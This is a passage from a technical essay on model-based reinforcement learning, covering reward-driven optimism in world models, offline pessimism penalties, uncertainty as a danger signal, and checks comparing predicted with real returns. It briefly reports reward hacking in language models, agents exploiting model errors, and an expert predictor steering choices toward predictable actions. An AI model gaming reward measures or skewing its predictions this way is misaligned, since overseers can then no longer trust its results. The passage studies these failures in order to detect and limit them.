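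At regular intervals, the researchers would run the current policy in the real environment and compare its average return with the model's prediction. They would also freeze copies of the policy at several points and keep training the model on new data from each copy. If the five premises describe the mechanism correctly, the gap between predicted and real returns should close for all the agents on the deterministic task, unless the constant weight is large enough to outweigh the data. On the task with random rewards, the gap should close for the last two optimistic agents but level off above zero for the one with the constant weight. With the small network, some gap may remain for every agent, and the researchers would check whether the reward term makes it larger. Two runs probably doubled the average score in Krull, so the comparison would also need many more than five seeds.

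## Keeping reward out of the model, or limiting its influence

The most direct way to prevent self-serving optimism is to block the reward gradient and train the model only to predict. But ordinary prediction training does not favor the details that matter for the task. A designer who wants the model to focus on those details has to let some information about reward back in, and then needs a way to limit its effects.

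### Where the learning signal comes from

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski gives a general argument for separating prediction from reward, which he describes as intuitive and conjectural. To learn, a system needs an update, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A predictor gets its updates directly from what it observes. If it predicted a 30% chance of rain and it rained, a higher probability would have been better.

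Learning to act is harder. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 7. It doesn't know which of its earlier actions led to the reward, or what it would have received for acting differently, so it can't tell whether 7 is good or bad. The usual solution is to use a predictor's output as a learning signal. In actor-critic learning, for example, the critic learns to predict total future reward. If its prediction rises after an action, the action was probably good, and the policy can learn from that.

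The predictions therefore serve as the standard for judging actions. If training can also raise them to make the policy look successful, they stop being informative. Demski compares this with classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these programs, a simple rule that produced good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules could then grow rich by activating useful ones without contributing anything. Demski concludes that an agent seems to need a predictive part that reward can't corrupt and a separate part that uses the predictions to choose actions.

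He finds this conclusion unsatisfying because processing power is limited, so "we need to focus on predicting important things", and what is important depends on the agent's goals. He would prefer a more unified way of learning, but for now he thinks any practical influence on the predictor puts the whole system at risk.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter objected that an agent can learn to act without a predictor. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that follows them. Many of these adjustments are wrong, because bad luck can follow a good action, but the mistakes tend to cancel out. Demski first replied that the method depends on dividing experience into episodes. He later called a version without episodes, which gives less weight to distant rewards, a "plausible counterexample". This weakens his claim that learning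 to act always requires a predictor, but it has much less effect on his warning about agents like Dreamer, whose policies learn from a model's predictions.

### What the model covers and what it predicts

Another commenter suggested letting the agent's goals influence the predictor only indirectly, as the human brain seems to do. The goals could affect where the agent looks, how strongly the predictor learns from each experience, and which memories it replays, but the updates would still be designed to improve accuracy. Demski broadly agreed, and added that it would help if the predictor had access to the acting part's plans, because it could then account for attempts to mislead it.

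These channels are safe if the weight given to an experience does not depend on how it turned out. Suppose an agent has recorded 100 tosses of a coin that pays for heads, and 50 were heads. If the agent counts every toss three times because the coin is important, it puts more effort into modelling the coin, but its estimated probability of heads stays at 0.5. If it instead replays heads twice as often as tails because wins seem more important, the estimate rises to 2/3. VMBPO deliberately weights its data by outcome in this way. Replaying memories is therefore safe only if the agent selects them without regard to the outcome, or corrects for the selection.

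This distinction is clear when a model keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, as UCRL2's does. In a neural network, many predictions share the same parameters, so extra weight on one can change another. The earlier model had to make one prediction for two doors and gave each a 50% chance of opening. If the door that always opens gets three times the weight, the best fit for both rises to 75%. The model becomes more optimistic about the locked door, even though the weights did not depend on the outcomes.

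If the locked door gets three times the weight instead, the shared prediction falls to 25%. In both cases, the prediction becomes more accurate for the door with more weight and less accurate for the other. A reward gradient would push the prediction up in both cases, provided the agent expected something valuable behind the doors. So the distinction partly holds in a shared network. Weighting by relevance can produce favourable errors, but it isn't consistently biased towards them. It may be if the agent judges relevance by predicted value, because the network then fits promising cases best and may predict similar success in neglected ones.

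The argument for letting reward guide the model also assumes that the model is limited by its capacity, which isn't always true. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, twice tried to train a robot's navigation model to rank action sequences correctly as well as predict their results. In the first attempt, the target ranking came from the model's own imagined trajectories, and the model ended up predicting the same trajectory for every action. This fits Demski's warning, since nothing outside the model determined the target. The second attempt took the ranking from the real environment, but the prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the model's top-ranked action still differed from the best one 94% of the time. Wang attributes the errors to things the robot couldn't observe, such as how obstacles would move, so using capacity better couldn't remove them.

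Even a predictor trained purely for accuracy can distort decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers an expert who predicts the result of each available action for someone who then chooses one. An expert who wants to be accurate has an incentive to steer the choice towards predictable actions. For example, the expert could understate the payoff of a better but riskier action, and nobody would then try it and discover the error. The paper proposes making several experts compete in a zero-sum game to remedy this. Training a model on a stored record doesn't directly create this incentive, because training treats the record as fixed. But a designer who repeatedly keeps whichever models were most accurate in use could select for the same behaviour.

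### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Other limits leave the model unchanged and restrict how the policy can use it. They are most common where the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset. Optimism is counterproductive there, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because the agent can't collect new data.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established the usual response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form of MOPO's penalised reward as

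r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u is the model's uncertainty, usually the disagreement within an ensemble. MOReL builds a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the policy from leaving the region the data cover. MOPO's formula is SOMBRL's exploration bonus with the sign reversed, so uncertainty now repels the agent instead of attracting it.

In the earlier example with 20 unfamiliar routes, at least one looked better than the familiar route 97% of the time. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each unfamiliar prediction, that figure falls to 2.7%. But if one of the unfamiliar routes were really worth 13, compared with 10 for the familiar one, the agent would miss it about 69% of the time with the same penalty.

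A newer method, MC-ETM, combines a penalty with a cut-off (*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Where the data support the model, the penalty is proportional to uncertainty. An imagined trajectory ends when it leaves this region, and the analysis gives it a one-time penalty of V_max, the largest possible value. The learned policy then falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur. If V_max is 100 and the best policy has a 1% chance of leaving the supported region, that risk adds at most 2 units to the bound. MnM's classifier term also penalizes unrealistic transitions, but its penalty depends on how well each transition matches the recorded data.

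Pessimism can trap an agent just as greedy choice can. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. The dataset covers only one arm, which pays 1 unit half the time. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the other arm, so with a big enough penalty on disagreement, the agent chose the familiar arm in all 100 rounds, however good the other one was. A second agent, trained without the penalty to do well on average across the ensemble's models, tried the unfamiliar arm for a while and then settled on the better one. If this takes ten tries, the second agent loses 3 units on average compared with always choosing the familiar arm when the unfamiliar arm pays 20% of the time, and gains 30 when it pays 80% of the time. The advantage depends on the agent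 being able to respond to results once it is in use.

For simulated robots, Ni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY, which uses uncertainty to decide when to end an imagined trajectory but does not reduce the reward for it. Most methods of this kind imagine only a few steps, but NEUBAY's trajectories often run for hundreds. Longer trajectories help because the agent adds an estimated value for the final state, and that estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate counts for 95% of its full amount after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. A tighter limit on uncertainty can therefore make an agent more optimistic. When the researchers set a much stricter limit, the trajectories became shorter, the overestimates grew, and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

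On the same datasets, MOPO scored 70.3 and the best pessimistic method 83.6. Adding a mild penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average, and the strongest penalty reduced it to 57.4. Yet on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8 and the best pessimistic model-based method 64.9. Pessimism is no longer the only workable approach to fixed data, but the right amount varies a lot between datasets. Finding it is also harder than these scores suggest, because Ni and colleagues, like the researchers they compare with, chose some settings by testing policies in the true environment, which an agent with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

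The right amount of pessimism can also depend on what the agent does next. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in experiments where agents continued to learn online, pessimistic policies did better on the original task and optimistic ones did better on new tasks. Its method, HiP3, trains a pool of policies with different balances of optimism and pessimism and learns which one to use in each state. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively on fixed data could increase reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward measure, once they started learning online.

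*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) reports success on real robots. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses ensemble disagreement both as an exploration bonus and to filter unreliable imagined trajectories out of policy training. It reports better results than earlier methods on driving, control and game benchmarks.

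### Uncertainty as a measure of danger

A penalty on uncertainty discourages the agent from going where its model may be wrong. Designers sometimes also use it for a different purpose, to keep the agent safe. In work accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop, Wang tested how well it serves that second purpose.

A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10 × 10 metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with a 32-beam lidar, which measures distances. At each step, the planner imagined 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and chose the one with the lowest cost. The cost was the remaining distance to the goal, plus a small charge for large actions and λ times a measure of risk. Wang compared four such measures:

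- the uncertainty of the dynamics model;
- a small network that predicted collisions, trained on about 50,000 examples from past episodes;
- the shortest lidar distance along the imagined path;
- the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle.

The model and planner stayed the same, and each result comes from 200 episodes with matching starting positions and obstacles. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

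| Risk measure | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Shortest lidar distance | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |

The uncertainty penalty was the only one that didn't reduce collisions. Wang found a correlation of just 0.108 between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the model could predict what would happen near it fairly well, so uncertainty there was low. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of them and into narrow gaps.

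The evidence that the penalty made things worse is weaker. Wang reports no test of the rise from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of episodes are treated as independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The overall correlation between uncertainty and danger is close to zero, although Wang describes uncertainty as anti-correlated with safety. The gap between uncertainty and the learned collision predictor at λ = 5 is much better established (p < 0.0001).

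The comparison also favours the lidar measures because they use the observed positions of the obstacles, which don't appear anywhere else in the planner's cost. The uncertainty penalty therefore had to substitute for a missing estimate of danger. MOPO's penalty has less to account for, because it corrects a predicted reward that can already include the cost of a collision. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent can't observe everything and costs change abruptly, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in smoother, fully observable ones.

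Despite these limitations, the result matters for any method that relies on uncertainty. A limit based on epistemic uncertainty can stop a model from predicting far more reward than the data allow, but it doesn't show which mistakes would do serious harm. After 10,000 recorded crossings of a mountain path with a 5% risk of a fall, the estimated risk is typically off by only 0.2 percentage points. An uncertainty penalty would therefore do little to discourage taking the path, although one crossing in 20 ends in a fall. The designer has to account for the harm of a fall in the reward or add a separate estimate of danger. Wang recommends checking any such estimate against real outcomes before using it.

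This failure differs from the one in Dreamer-type models, where uncertainty stayed low while the model's errors grew. Wang's four models all passed a calibration test, so their uncertainty could track prediction errors reasonably well and still be a poor guide to collisions.

### Checking the model's promises

If a designer lets reward influence a model, a second model trained only to predict can serve as a check. The designer can run the same policy in both models and compare the predicted returns. A large difference suggests that the reward term has inflated one of them. In the coin example, the reward term raised the modelled probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.62. Comparison with a model trained only to predict the same tosses would reveal this difference of 0.12 without new data.

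A second model can also help catch exploitation. The first model predicts an average of 11.7 for the most attractive of the 20 unfamiliar routes, whose true value is 8. A second model with independent errors would predict 8 on average, because the planner didn't choose the route based on that model's mistakes. But models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model would predict about 11, which is still above the familiar route's 10. The check also weakens if the planner searches for plans that look good in both models, since it then selects for the errors of both.

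The ensemble that Berger and colleagues added to their Dreamer-type models shows how hard it is to make a check independent. They trained it separately and blocked its gradients from reaching the world model, but its members learned to predict the world model's own compressed states. The ensemble could identify unfamiliar transitions between those states, but had no separate way to check whether the states still matched reality. A more independent check would need its own observation encoder and, ideally, its own share of the data.

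Comparing predicted with real returns avoids this problem because the real returns come from the environment. Berger and colleagues let the policy act in imagination for 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the simulator and subtracted the real reward from the predicted one at each step. They repeated this from 1,000 starting states in each of five training runs per task. Because the actions were identical, the policy's reactions to different states couldn't cause the gap. The model's reward predictions were accurate when it received new observations at every step, so the overestimates came from long stretches of imagination.

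This test requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. With a real robot, one usually has to compare averages over whole episodes, which is slower. If returns have a standard deviation of 3, reducing the standard error to 0.25 takes about 144 episodes, which is just about enough to detect an overestimate of 0.5.

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that DreamerV3's imagined rewards were 50 times the real ones in a maze task with sparse rewards. This ratio can be misleading when real rewards are close to zero, since an imagined reward of 1 is 50 times a real reward of 0.02. The preprint, by an independent researcher, also describes a warning sign that appeared in the model's training losses about 50,000 steps before the failure, which would be useful if other researchers could reproduce it.

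A small gap between predicted and real return works better as a test than as a training goal. An agent that received extra reward for matching its predictions could favour actions with predictable results, much like the expert in *Joint Scoring Rules*. In the pendulum task described earlier, an agent that did nothing would match its prediction perfectly, because its predicted and real returns would both be 0.
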